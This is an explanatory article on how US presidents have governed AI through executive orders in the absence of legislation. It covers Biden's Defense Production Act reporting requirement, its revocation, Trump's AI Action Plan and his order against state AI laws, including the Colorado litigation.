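# Executive orders as a substitute for slow AI legislation in the United States

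## What can a president do about AI without a new law?

An executive order is a written, numbered instruction from the president to federal agencies. Congress has passed no general law on advanced artificial intelligence, and since 2023 two presidents have set most federal AI policy through such orders. Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, which, among other things, required developers of the largest AI models to report to the government. Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025 and has since signed other orders, including one against state AI laws. Another, signed in June 2026, set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time). How far such orders can replace legislation depends first on the president's legal power to act alone, which is broad within the government but fairly limited outside it.

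### Where an order gets its force

The Constitution does not mention executive orders, and no statute gives the president a general power to issue them. *Executive Orders* (Richards 2021), a guide written for Congress, traces their authority to the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution and to powers that Congress has delegated. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* (2010) quotes the standard description, written by a House committee in 1957, that orders founded on the Constitution or a statute "may have the force and effect of law." An order founded on neither expresses what the president wants but has no legal force.

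A president can usually direct federal agencies without a new law. Agency heads work for the president, who can tell them what to study, buy or propose, as long as the instruction fits the statutes they administer. Private companies do not work for the president, so an executive order alone cannot give them new duties. Harry Truman could desegregate the armed forces by order in 1948 because he was their commander in chief, but desegregating restaurants required an act of Congress, which passed in 1964.

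President Truman exceeded the limits of his power in 1952, when he ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills to head off a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court held the seizure unlawful in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer* (1952). Courts still use the test from Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which sorts presidential acts by whether Congress has authorized them, opposed them, or been silent.

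A president has the most power when he acts with Congress's express or implied authorization, because he can then use his own powers plus any that Congress can delegate. Biden claimed this authorization for his reporting requirement under the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president direct and survey private industry for national defense. His claim depends on interpreting the DPA to cover such a requirement.

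Jackson described a "zone of twilight" where Congress has neither granted nor denied the president a power. The president can rely only on his independent powers there, though Jackson allowed that congressional "inertia, indifference or quiescence" may in practice invite him to act. Suppose a president ordered every developer to hand over frontier models for testing and cited no statute, only his duty to protect the nation. The order would probably fall in this zone, because Congress has neither required nor forbidden such tests. It would probably fail, since Jackson denied that being commander in chief of the army and navy also makes the president commander in chief of the country's industries.

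A president's power is at its "lowest ebb" when used against the will of Congress. This would be the case if a president withheld grants from states because they had passed AI laws, when Congress had appropriated the money without any such condition. Richards describes how the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the same tactic in immigration policy when it ruled against Trump's first-term order denying grants to "sanctuary" cities. The court held that the power to spend belongs to Congress, which had not delegated it to the president.

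The boundaries between these categories are not sharp, and later action by Congress can move an order from one to another. Warren Harding created a petroleum reserve in Alaska by executive order in 1923, though he may have lacked authority to include land under water. The Supreme Court held in 1997 that Congress had ratified the order when it passed the Alaska Statehood Act. Congress's refusal to grant a power can also matter. In the steel case, the majority noted that Congress had considered and rejected seizure as a way of settling strikes in 1947.

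### The tools and whom they reach

A president can instruct agencies on how to use AI, what to research and which rules to start writing. These instructions apply directly only to the government. A president can issue them quickly, but any later president can revoke them just as quickly.

A president can set terms for AI companies that want federal contracts, as presidents have long done for contractors under a 1949 procurement statute. The government is a large enough customer that these terms can influence products sold to everyone, but a developer with no federal business can ignore them. Courts also check that the terms are related to procurement, and they can reject terms that conflict with other laws. In 1996, a federal appeals court struck down Bill Clinton's order against contractors that permanently replaced striking workers because it conflicted with labor law.

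Conditions on grants reach states, universities and anyone else who takes federal money, within the limits set by the sanctuary city case. Lawsuits can also reach states and companies that take no federal money, but the Justice Department must base its claim on the Constitution or an existing statute, and a judge decides whether the claim is valid. An executive order cannot by itself preempt, or override, state law. An order like Trump's, which tells government lawyers to challenge state AI laws, changes those laws only if the lawyers win.

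To bind an unwilling private company, a president generally has to rely on an existing statute, such as the Defense Production Act (DPA) or export control law, which requires a license before a technology goes abroad or to a foreign national. Such statutes can be applied broadly. In April 2020, Trump used the DPA to direct his Secretary of Agriculture to keep meat and poultry plants running through the pandemic. They also impose conditions. Under the DPA, the president must find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the defense need cannot be met otherwise, before controlling its general distribution in the civilian market.

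Finally, a president can ask AI companies to sign voluntary agreements. These apply only to companies that sign, and only for as long as they choose to comply. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, tests frontier models under such agreements. The accord that AI executives signed at the White House in September 2026 is also voluntary.

### Notice and comment, and the tariff ruling

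Speed is the main attraction of an executive order, but much of it disappears once an agency has to turn the order into a rule that binds the public. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, take public comments, and answer the significant ones before the final rule takes effect. This process, called notice and comment, usually takes many months. The Supreme Court has held that the act does not cover the president's own actions, so nobody can overturn an order on the ground that the president consulted no one. But Richards points out that people can challenge what an agency does to carry the order out. Congress exempted some subjects from notice and comment, including military and foreign affairs functions, grants, and contracts, which helps explain why presidents who want to act quickly favor those routes.

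A court can strike down a rule that followed every required procedure if the agency lacked the authority to make it. Under the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court expects clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a matter of vast economic or political importance. The Court has used this reasoning to block a vaccine mandate covering 84 million Americans and the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt. In both cases, the wording of a statute could be stretched to cover what the government did. A licensing system for frontier models based on a phrase in a 1950 statute would be open to the same objection.

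The most recent test concerned tariffs that Trump had imposed by executive order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat "regulate" imports, among other things. On February 20, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. By then, the government had collected more than $200 billion, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026).

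No majority of the justices held that the major questions doctrine applies to emergency laws. Only Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett relied on it. They wrote that it has no exception for emergency statutes, and they applied it to the president himself, not just to an agency. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson reached the same result by an ordinary reading of the text and saw no need for the doctrine. The Regulatory Review concludes that the doctrine now looks "more tenuous."

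That offers only modest comfort to a president who wants to stretch an old statute to cover AI. No president had ever found a tariff power in IEEPA, and all six justices in the majority treated that as strong evidence against the tariffs. The first use of any statute to govern AI models would face the same argument. But the ruling also depended heavily on the fact that tariffs are taxes, and the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress. The Court left the president's other IEEPA powers alone, including the power to block transactions in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest. An order keeping a foreign buyer away from American AI would therefore have a much stronger legal basis than an order telling an American company what it may release at home.

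### What Congress has done

Biden and the Senate's leader at the time both wanted Congress to act on AI, rather than rely on executive orders alone. Biden's administration called on lawmakers to follow his 2023 order with policies of their own, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, had launched a framework for AI legislation in June 2023 and sought support for it from both parties.

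Members of Congress have introduced many AI bills, but few have become law. Counts differ because sources define an AI bill differently. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence* found at least 75 in the Congress of 2021–22, six of which became law, and at least 40 more by June 2023, none of which had been enacted. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, a tracker kept by a government relations firm, counted 107 bills before Congress in 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counted hundreds since 2017, with fewer than 30 enacted by May 2025. None of those laws created broad authority to regulate AI.

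Most bills on any subject die, so a low pass rate proves little. According to MultiState's figures, the states enacted 145 of 1,208 AI bills in 2025, or 12 percent, compared with 8 percent for Congress in 2021–22. The kinds of measures Congress passes are more informative. Nearly half of the AI measures it had enacted by May 2025 were provisions in spending or defense acts. In August 2026, the law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which follows selected bills, listed only one as enacted, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which deals with intimate images published without consent, including AI-made ones.

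In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The senators' reasons are less clear than the result. In her column for federal lawyers, *Developing or Using Artificial Intelligence?*, Cissy Jackson (2025) guessed that a survey might turn up 99 different reasons.

The idea returned in a milder form on June 4, 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate their use. In return, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish how they handle catastrophic risk, which the draft defines as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths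 or injuries or over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. Safety groups liked the attention to catastrophic risk but criticized the preemption. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said the draft would turn the minimum protections set by state laws into a federal maximum.

The Senate came closest to passing an AI safety law on September 29, 2026, when Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked for unanimous consent to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the board would set enforceable standards, and developers would have to give it access to new frontier models at least 45 days before release and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours for an imminent threat to national security. The request failed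 the same afternoon because a single objection blocks unanimous consent, and Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. Cruz said that the bill gave the board and the department too much power, that he wanted a role for independent judges, and that any federal standard must also deal with the patchwork of state laws.

### Slow, divided or unwilling

People who defend governing by executive order often say that Congress is slow, which seems fair for 2023 and 2024. A bipartisan Senate group led by Schumer recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI and its safeguards over three years, but little followed. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, blame Schumer's choice to do much of the work in private. Warner's simpler explanation is that Congress does nothing "until we have a holy heck moment."

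By autumn 2026, the delay in Congress owed less to slowness and more to disagreement, which did not follow party lines neatly. Cruz, the Republican leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design against catastrophic risks and let the government block an unsafe model, subject to challenge in court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, citing Reuters, reported that the dispute was over who would run the safety tests, and that no text had been released. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were jointly pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill.

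The White House and the House leadership, by contrast, were declining to regulate AI because they believed regulation would do harm. Trump called efforts to limit the technology a "conspiracy," and on the day of Cruz's objection Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation. An executive order cannot be a stopgap for a law that the president does not want.

The distinction also has legal consequences. In Jackson's scheme, a president has some room to act when Congress has simply not acted, but can lose it when Congress has expressed a decision. A failed request for unanimous consent is not such a decision. The 99 to 1 vote is better evidence of what Congress wants, though one chamber's vote is not a statute, and a court might give it little weight.

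Political scientists have asked whether presidents issue more orders when Congress is gridlocked. *The Presidential Power of Unilateral Action* (Moe and Howell, 1999) explains why they might. A president can act first and alone, and vague statutes give him room to do so. To undo his action, Congress must assemble majorities in both chambers and usually override a veto. But *Legislative Capacity and Executive Unilateralism* (Bolton and Thrower, 2016), which examines orders from 1905 to 2013, finds that the pattern depends on how well equipped Congress is to resist. Before the mid-1940s, when Congress had few resources, presidents issued more orders when they faced an opposed Congress. Since then, they have issued fewer when facing one. The idea that gridlock produces orders therefore fits the earlier period better than the modern one. Two presidents are too few to test it on AI, but Biden's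 order fits the idea because he signed it while Republicans held the House, whereas Trump signed his while his own party controlled both chambers.

That control ends in January, when Democrats take over both chambers after winning majorities in the November 2026 midterms (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). AI has become an issue in the contest to lead Senate Democrats. Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Schumer, promises mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and a joint congressional committee. Senator John Hickenlooper complained in a letter that the Senate "is acting too slowly" and proposed a select committee with the resources to keep pace with the technology (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He is more or less asking for the capacity that Bolton and Thrower found to matter. *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (Associated Press, 2026) described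 Senate Democrats as still debating how best to set guardrails quickly.

As of early December 2026, there is no general AI law, but there are several drafts and a new majority that wants one. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), by Smith, Lisa Klaassen and Kate Klonick, describes a federal standard as possible. But a law would need Republican votes and probably Trump's signature. Hickenlooper's letter put the Democrats at no more than 56 Senate seats, while ending debate on most bills takes 60 votes and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber.

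## How did Biden's order make AI companies report to the government, and what survived its revocation?

Most of Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023, assigned work to federal agencies. They had to write safety guidelines, build tools for testing models, assess the risks of AI to critical infrastructure and appoint chief AI officers. Section 4.2 instead put duties on private companies, and Biden relied mainly on the Defense Production Act (DPA) for the authority to impose them.

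### What companies had to report

Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These were broadly capable models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Such tasks included helping non-experts make biological weapons and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

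Developers had to describe their current and planned training, including how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They had to report who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded them. Weights are the finished model's parameters, and anyone who steals a copy can run the model without its developer. Developers also had to report the results of red-team tests, which look for flaws and dangerous abilities, and describe what they had done in response. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote guidance on these tests, developers had to include the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

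Separately, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

Section 4.2 did not require models to pass any test or developers to get permission before training or releasing them. A company could have reported that its model gave real help with a biological weapon and released it the next day without breaching this section. The government would have known about the danger but needed some other law to act.

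The order also told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who used their computers to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. For legal authority, Biden relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the statute at issue in the tariff case, and on a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks that Barack Obama had declared in 2015. The rules would have covered only foreign customers, so they would not have applied to an American company training a model in its own data center.

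### The compute thresholds

A developer cannot be sure before training how dangerous a model will be, so the order used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, as a rough measure of danger. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the reporting requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA.

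A standard rule of thumb puts training compute at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the fragments of text a model learns from. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training process corrects it. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, had 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

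6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

That is 38 percent of the threshold, though the model was one of the largest of its day. A model of the same size would have needed about 41 trillion training tokens to exceed the threshold.

Companies had to report a cluster if its machines were in a single data center, connected by fast links, and had a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about 11.6 days. Real training runs usually achieve less than half of the theoretical maximum, so a month is more realistic. A cluster of this size would have needed about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, then the standard for training large models. Meta used about 16,000 to train Llama 3.1.

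### From survey to proposed rule

Biden's order relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act (50 U.S.C. 4555), which lets the president demand reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony from any person as "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to enforce or administer the act. This authority specifically includes studies of how well American industry can support the national defense. Biden did not use the act's best-known powers, which let the president put defense orders ahead of civilian ones and subsidize production, on AI developers.

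Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs such studies, sent AI developers a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before Biden's deadline. The survey let the bureau collect its first answers without notice and comment. Section 705 bars the government from publishing the answers unless the president finds that withholding them would harm the national defense, so they are not public.

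The order called for reports "on an ongoing basis," but a survey collects information only once, so in September 2024 the bureau proposed a rule in the Federal Register (2024) to require regular reports. Each quarter, a company would have had to notify the bureau if it was training a model with more than 10^26 operations or acquiring a cluster above the threshold, or planned to do either within six months. The bureau would then have sent detailed questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company that stopped such work would still have had to confirm this for seven more quarters. The bureau left biological models to a separate survey.

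The reporting duty would have applied to few companies. The bureau estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and noted that the model threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use." The first models that outside estimates clearly put above 10^26 operations, such as xAI's Grok 3, came out in February 2025, a few weeks after the revocation. But the duty also covered planned training, so it would have applied to their developers before then.

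Comments on the proposed rule closed on October 11, 2024. Commerce had not issued a final version when Trump took office.

### Whether the DPA fits AI

In the proposed rule, the government justifies using the Defense Production Act (DPA) by arguing that the defense industry needs AI models that are available, reliable and hard to sabotage. Makers of aircraft, satellites and security software already build AI into their products, and more capable models could improve those products. The government says it cannot tell whether to subsidize new models or fix weaknesses in existing ones unless it knows who is building models and how they perform in tests. It also needs to know what an enemy could do with them.

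Ashley Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center, argues that this stretches the statute too far. Mehra concedes that section 705 is broadly worded, but says the president may collect information only to enforce or administer the DPA, whose purpose is to secure critical goods for the national defense. Presidents have mostly used the DPA to address shortages of tangible goods, such as ventilators in 2020, and AI is not in short supply. On this view, Biden was gathering information for future AI regulation, which Congress had not authorized.

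Part of this argument seems weak. Mehra quotes the order's concerns about fraud, discrimination and the labeling of AI-made content to show that it was about general social harms. Those passages come from the opening sections, which introduce an order covering subjects as varied as civil rights and immigration. Section 4.2 itself refers to national defense and critical infrastructure, and the DPA's definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure. The lack of a shortage also matters less for a survey than for an order controlling production, since one reason to survey an industry is to find out whether a shortage is coming.

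The objection about purpose is harder to answer, because the AI rule looks more like supervision than an industry study. It would have required quarterly reports with no end date, including on whether a model could copy itself. Commerce's surveys usually ask about subjects such as employment, supply chains and finances. In November 2026, for example, Commerce and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers to find out what was holding back 3D printing in the defense industry, according to Newsroom America. Commerce could reply that AI changes too quickly for a single survey to stay useful, and that the military has good reason to worry about software that copies itself.

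Mehra also suggests that the cost of reporting might trigger the major questions doctrine, but this seems unlikely. The bureau estimated that reporting would take all companies together 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours each if there were 15. Mehra's cost estimate includes delays to new products, but the rule did not require companies to delay products.

Mehra thinks the president could lawfully use the DPA to make AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities, provided the order identified specific foreign threats and tied each demand to a defense need. The two sides therefore disagree largely about how closely the reports must serve the national defense, and a better-drafted order might have met much of the criticism. No court is known to have ruled on the question before Trump revoked the order.

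Other critics object to how presidents use the DPA generally. In *The Defense Production Act* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Colin Grabow calls it a "general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention" used by both parties. Recent spending gives this some support. The Trump administration put $42 million of DPA money toward a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). But the law's definition of national defense names energy production and not AI, so the text may support the pipeline more strongly than it supports the AI reporting requirement.

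### A law that keeps expiring

Most of the DPA lapses unless Congress renews it. It lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, and again for some weeks in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four sections that never expire. Section 705, the legal basis for the reporting duty, is not among them, so the duty would have lost that basis during the 2025 lapse even if Trump had not revoked Biden's order.

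The act is in force as of early December 2026, but the stopgap spending law signed in September extended it only to December 11, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). A House bill would renew it until September 2031. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) reports that the bill passed committee by 41 votes to 0 in April but had no Senate companion by August. The bill would also let the government put its orders ahead of others only in declared emergencies, including natural disasters and public health emergencies.

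The Biden administration had used the Defense Production Act (DPA) to ask AI companies about their safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the Pentagon under Trump had threatened to use the same act to make the company drop its limits on military use of its model Claude. Anthropic had refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk instead, so this use of the DPA also went untested.

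### What survived the revocation

Trump revoked Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, within hours of taking office, through Order 14148, which cancelled dozens of Biden's orders and actions. The revocation did not automatically cancel everything agencies had already done under Order 14110. Three days later, Trump signed Order 14179, which told officials to review those actions and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with his policy of American dominance in AI.

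The reporting duty ended because Commerce had no instruction to keep collecting reports and the proposed rule had never taken effect. A final rule would have been harder to remove, because an agency normally has to repeat notice and comment to repeal one. The Biden administration took more than ten months to propose the rule, which left little time to finish it before Biden left office. The cloud rule, which Commerce proposed in January 2024, was also unfinished.

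The legal power behind the reports survived the order's revocation. Section 705 is a statute, and a 2012 Obama order gave Commerce the authority to use it. The Congressional Research Service still treated that order as current in August 2026. As long as Congress keeps renewing the DPA, Commerce could send AI developers another survey without a new executive order, though it would face the same legal objections.

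The AI Safety Institute survived under a new name. Commerce had set it up within NIST in late 2023 to develop tests for advanced models, and in August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and put more emphasis on national security and American competitiveness. Because companies had agreed to the testing, the institute didn't need the DPA's authority to continue it after the revocation.

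In April 2025, the White House budget office replaced the memorandum on agencies' own use of AI that it had issued under Biden in March 2024, but kept much of its structure. Agencies still had to have chief AI officers, test AI systems, and assess their effects before using them for high-stakes decisions. The new memorandum dropped requirements aimed at algorithmic discrimination. Trump could not have left agencies without guidance, because a 2020 law required the budget office to issue it.

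NIST's guidance survived with the least change. Under Biden's order, the agency had published advice in July 2024 on managing the risks of generative AI and on developing such models securely. The revocation did not withdraw these documents. They are voluntary, so keeping them placed very little burden on the new administration.

The parts of Biden's order that survived its revocation either had support elsewhere in law or required nothing of companies that did not want to cooperate. The reporting requirement, which had been the main exception to the government's hands-off treatment of developers, ended outright.

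Not all orders end this quickly. Political scientist Sharece Thrower studied orders issued between 1937 and 2013 in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017) and found that how long an order lasts depends on both its characteristics when issued and later changes in the political environment. Politics seems to explain most of why Order 14110 was revoked so soon, since Trump had campaigned on repealing it. But a fair amount of the work it started continued after January 2025, even though a count of revocations would treat the whole order as ending then.

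The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some tasks in Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models, Order 14409, resemble those in Biden's order, though the reviews of new models under Trump's order are voluntary.

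## What have Trump's AI Action Plan and his order against state AI laws achieved without Congress?

Order 14179, which started the review of Biden's work, also required Trump's advisers to write a plan for AI. The White House published it on July 23, 2025, as *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. An earlier request for public ideas drew more than 10,000 comments, according to *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*, a response from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. According to the encyclopedia article *AI Action Plan*, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy drafted the Plan, its adviser Dean Ball was the main staff author, and the Plan contains more than 90 recommended actions.

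The Plan's three pillars are speeding up AI innovation, building data centers and other infrastructure, and leading abroad in AI diplomacy and security. It is not binding on companies. The *2025 AI Action Plan* entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, classes the Plan as applying mainly to the government, and even for the government it contains only recommendations.

### What agencies did with the Plan

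Trump signed three orders along with the Plan to put some of its recommendations into effect. The first, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government," directs agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to write these principles into contracts. None of this required a new law. The effect on the models is probably small because, under the guidance, agencies mostly ask vendors for documents that large developers already publish, such as usage policies and technical descriptions.

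The order on data center permits met limits in existing law sooner. It covers projects that cost at least $500 million or add more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand, and tells agencies to offer federal land and look for exemptions from environmental review. The Plan had also suggested a nationwide permit for data centers built on wetlands. In January 2026, the Army Corps of Engineers added data centers to its existing permit for commercial buildings but kept that permit's limit of half an acre of lost wetland or stream. The Clean Water Act allows such general permits only where the environmental harm is minimal, so the administration would need Congress to change the act to go much further.

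The third order told the Commerce Department to promote exports of American AI as complete packages, from chips to finished applications. Commerce launched the program in October 2025 without a new law. The order also promises buyers federal financing, some of it from lenders such as the Export-Import Bank, whose charter Congress must renew periodically.

Agencies carried out other recommendations under their existing authority, without any further order. The Plan recommended that CAISI evaluate Chinese models, and in September 2025 CAISI published tests of downloadable models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The Plan also recommended that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, review Biden-era cases that might burden AI. In December 2025, the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake customer reviews.

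It was harder to carry out the Plan's recommendation that agencies limit AI-related funding for states whose AI rules might make the money less effective. Five months after the Plan, Trump made this part of a much broader order against state AI laws.

### An order issued after Congress had said no

By December 2025, Congress had twice declined to block state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against blocking them in July. Republican leaders then tried to add a ban on such laws to the annual defense bill, but gave up in early December. Trump signed Executive Order 14365, his order against state AI laws, on December 11.

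The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), argues for one "minimally burdensome" national standard in place of 50 state ones. It says that differing state laws are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups, that some force companies to build ideological bias into their models, and that some apply outside the state that passed them. Republican members of Congress made a similar case in a letter to the Commerce Department, published by the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans. S&P Global reports that the letter also objected that New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for large developers, makes the state a "de facto national regulator."

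The patchwork argument has some force for general-purpose models. A developer cannot easily train a different model for each state, so the strictest large state may set the rules for everyone. The argument is weaker for laws about how businesses use AI in hiring or lending, since employers and banks already follow different rules in different states. It also supports a federal standard, which the order does not contain. The order says that the administration must work "with the Congress" to create one and must "check" the worst state laws until then.

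The order could not override state AI laws on its own, as the law firm ZwillGen explained in *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025). The Constitution makes itself, federal statutes and treaties supreme over state law, but it does not mention presidential instructions. In 2005, George W. Bush issued a memorandum telling state courts to comply with an international court's ruling on Mexican prisoners. Texas refused, and the Supreme Court sided with Texas in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). Bush could at least cite a treaty, whereas Order 14365 names no statute that displaces state AI laws.

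Trump therefore told agencies to look for ways to use the law as it stood:

- The Attorney General had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. The list had to include any that make models "alter their truthful outputs" or that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.
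- Commerce also had 90 days to make states with listed laws ineligible for certain broadband money, as far as federal law allows. Other agencies had to consider similar conditions on their own grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, had to consider a federal reporting standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
- The FTC had 90 days to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that require changes to truthful outputs.

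The Justice Department had created its task force by January 9, 2026, according to a CBS News report cited by the law firm Baker Botts. Commerce's two tasks and the FTC's one were due on March 11 but were still unfinished six weeks later, according to *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (Axios, 2026). The FCC's task was on hold because its 90-day period starts only when Commerce publishes the list.

Part of the delay may be due to the difficulty of the legal work. The order suggests arguing that state laws burden interstate commerce. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. The order also suggests arguing that existing federal regulations preempt state laws, but there are few federal AI regulations to cite, and Trump weakened the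 argument by removing federal rules. Had Commerce finished Biden's reporting rule and Trump kept it, government lawyers could at least have argued that it displaced state reporting laws.

In a proposed policy statement published in July 2026, the FTC said that companies may be deceiving consumers if they distort a model's answers for undisclosed ideological ends, and that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme" (FTC, 2026). Colorado had already revised the law by then (Arnold & Porter, 2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the commission cannot preempt state laws that Congress has not displaced, and that judging the accuracy of AI outputs would violate the First Amendment (EFF, 2026). The preemption objection looks strong, because a policy statement tells people how an agency reads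 the law, and a court would still have to find a real conflict between the state law and the FTC Act, which does not mention AI.

### Colorado

The order names only one state law, Colorado's 2024 act on "algorithmic discrimination." That act required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. It exempted tools meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. It was due to take effect on June 30, 2026.

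Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued Colorado over its AI act on April 9. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists six constitutional claims, including that the act violated free speech by forcing developers to promote the state's views. The Justice Department moved to join the case on April 24. Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) called this the administration's first move in court against state AI regulation.

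The Justice Department (2026) based its main claim on equal protection, not preemption. It argued that the act violated the Fourteenth Amendment by making companies prevent unintended differences in outcomes by race or sex while allowing some discrimination in favor of diversity. The department could have made this claim without Order 14365, because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 already lets the Attorney General join equal protection cases of general public importance. The order probably changed the department's priorities.

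On April 27, a magistrate judge paused enforcement of the act, so Colorado could not investigate or penalize violations until two weeks after a ruling on a preliminary injunction, which xAI had not yet requested. The judge did not decide whether the act was constitutional. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, a Democrat, had agreed to the pause because the legislature was expected to rewrite the act. The order also suspended the other deadlines in the case (U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, 2026).

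The legislature rewrote the law, and Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on May 14. The new law removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains. It also drops the bias audits and the diversity provision that the Justice Department had attacked, according to Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026). Companies must still meet transparency and documentation requirements, and consumers will have rights when an automated tool "materially influences" an important decision about them. These rules take effect on January 1, 2027, though xAI's lawsuit, still pending in May, could delay them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

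The administration got most of what it wanted in Colorado, but the order was probably not the main cause. Polis had asked for changes when he signed the original act in 2024, and the legislature had already postponed it in August 2025, according to an analysis on LexBlog. A group that Polis convened, made up of technology companies, businesses, labor organizations and progressive groups, then negotiated the replacement. One sponsor called it a bill "nobody's happy with, but everyone can live with," according to ArcaMax. The lawsuit may have made the state less willing to keep the diversity provision. But Colorado's business lobby and governor had wanted a weaker law for two years, and a state whose leaders supported its AI law would have been a much harder target.

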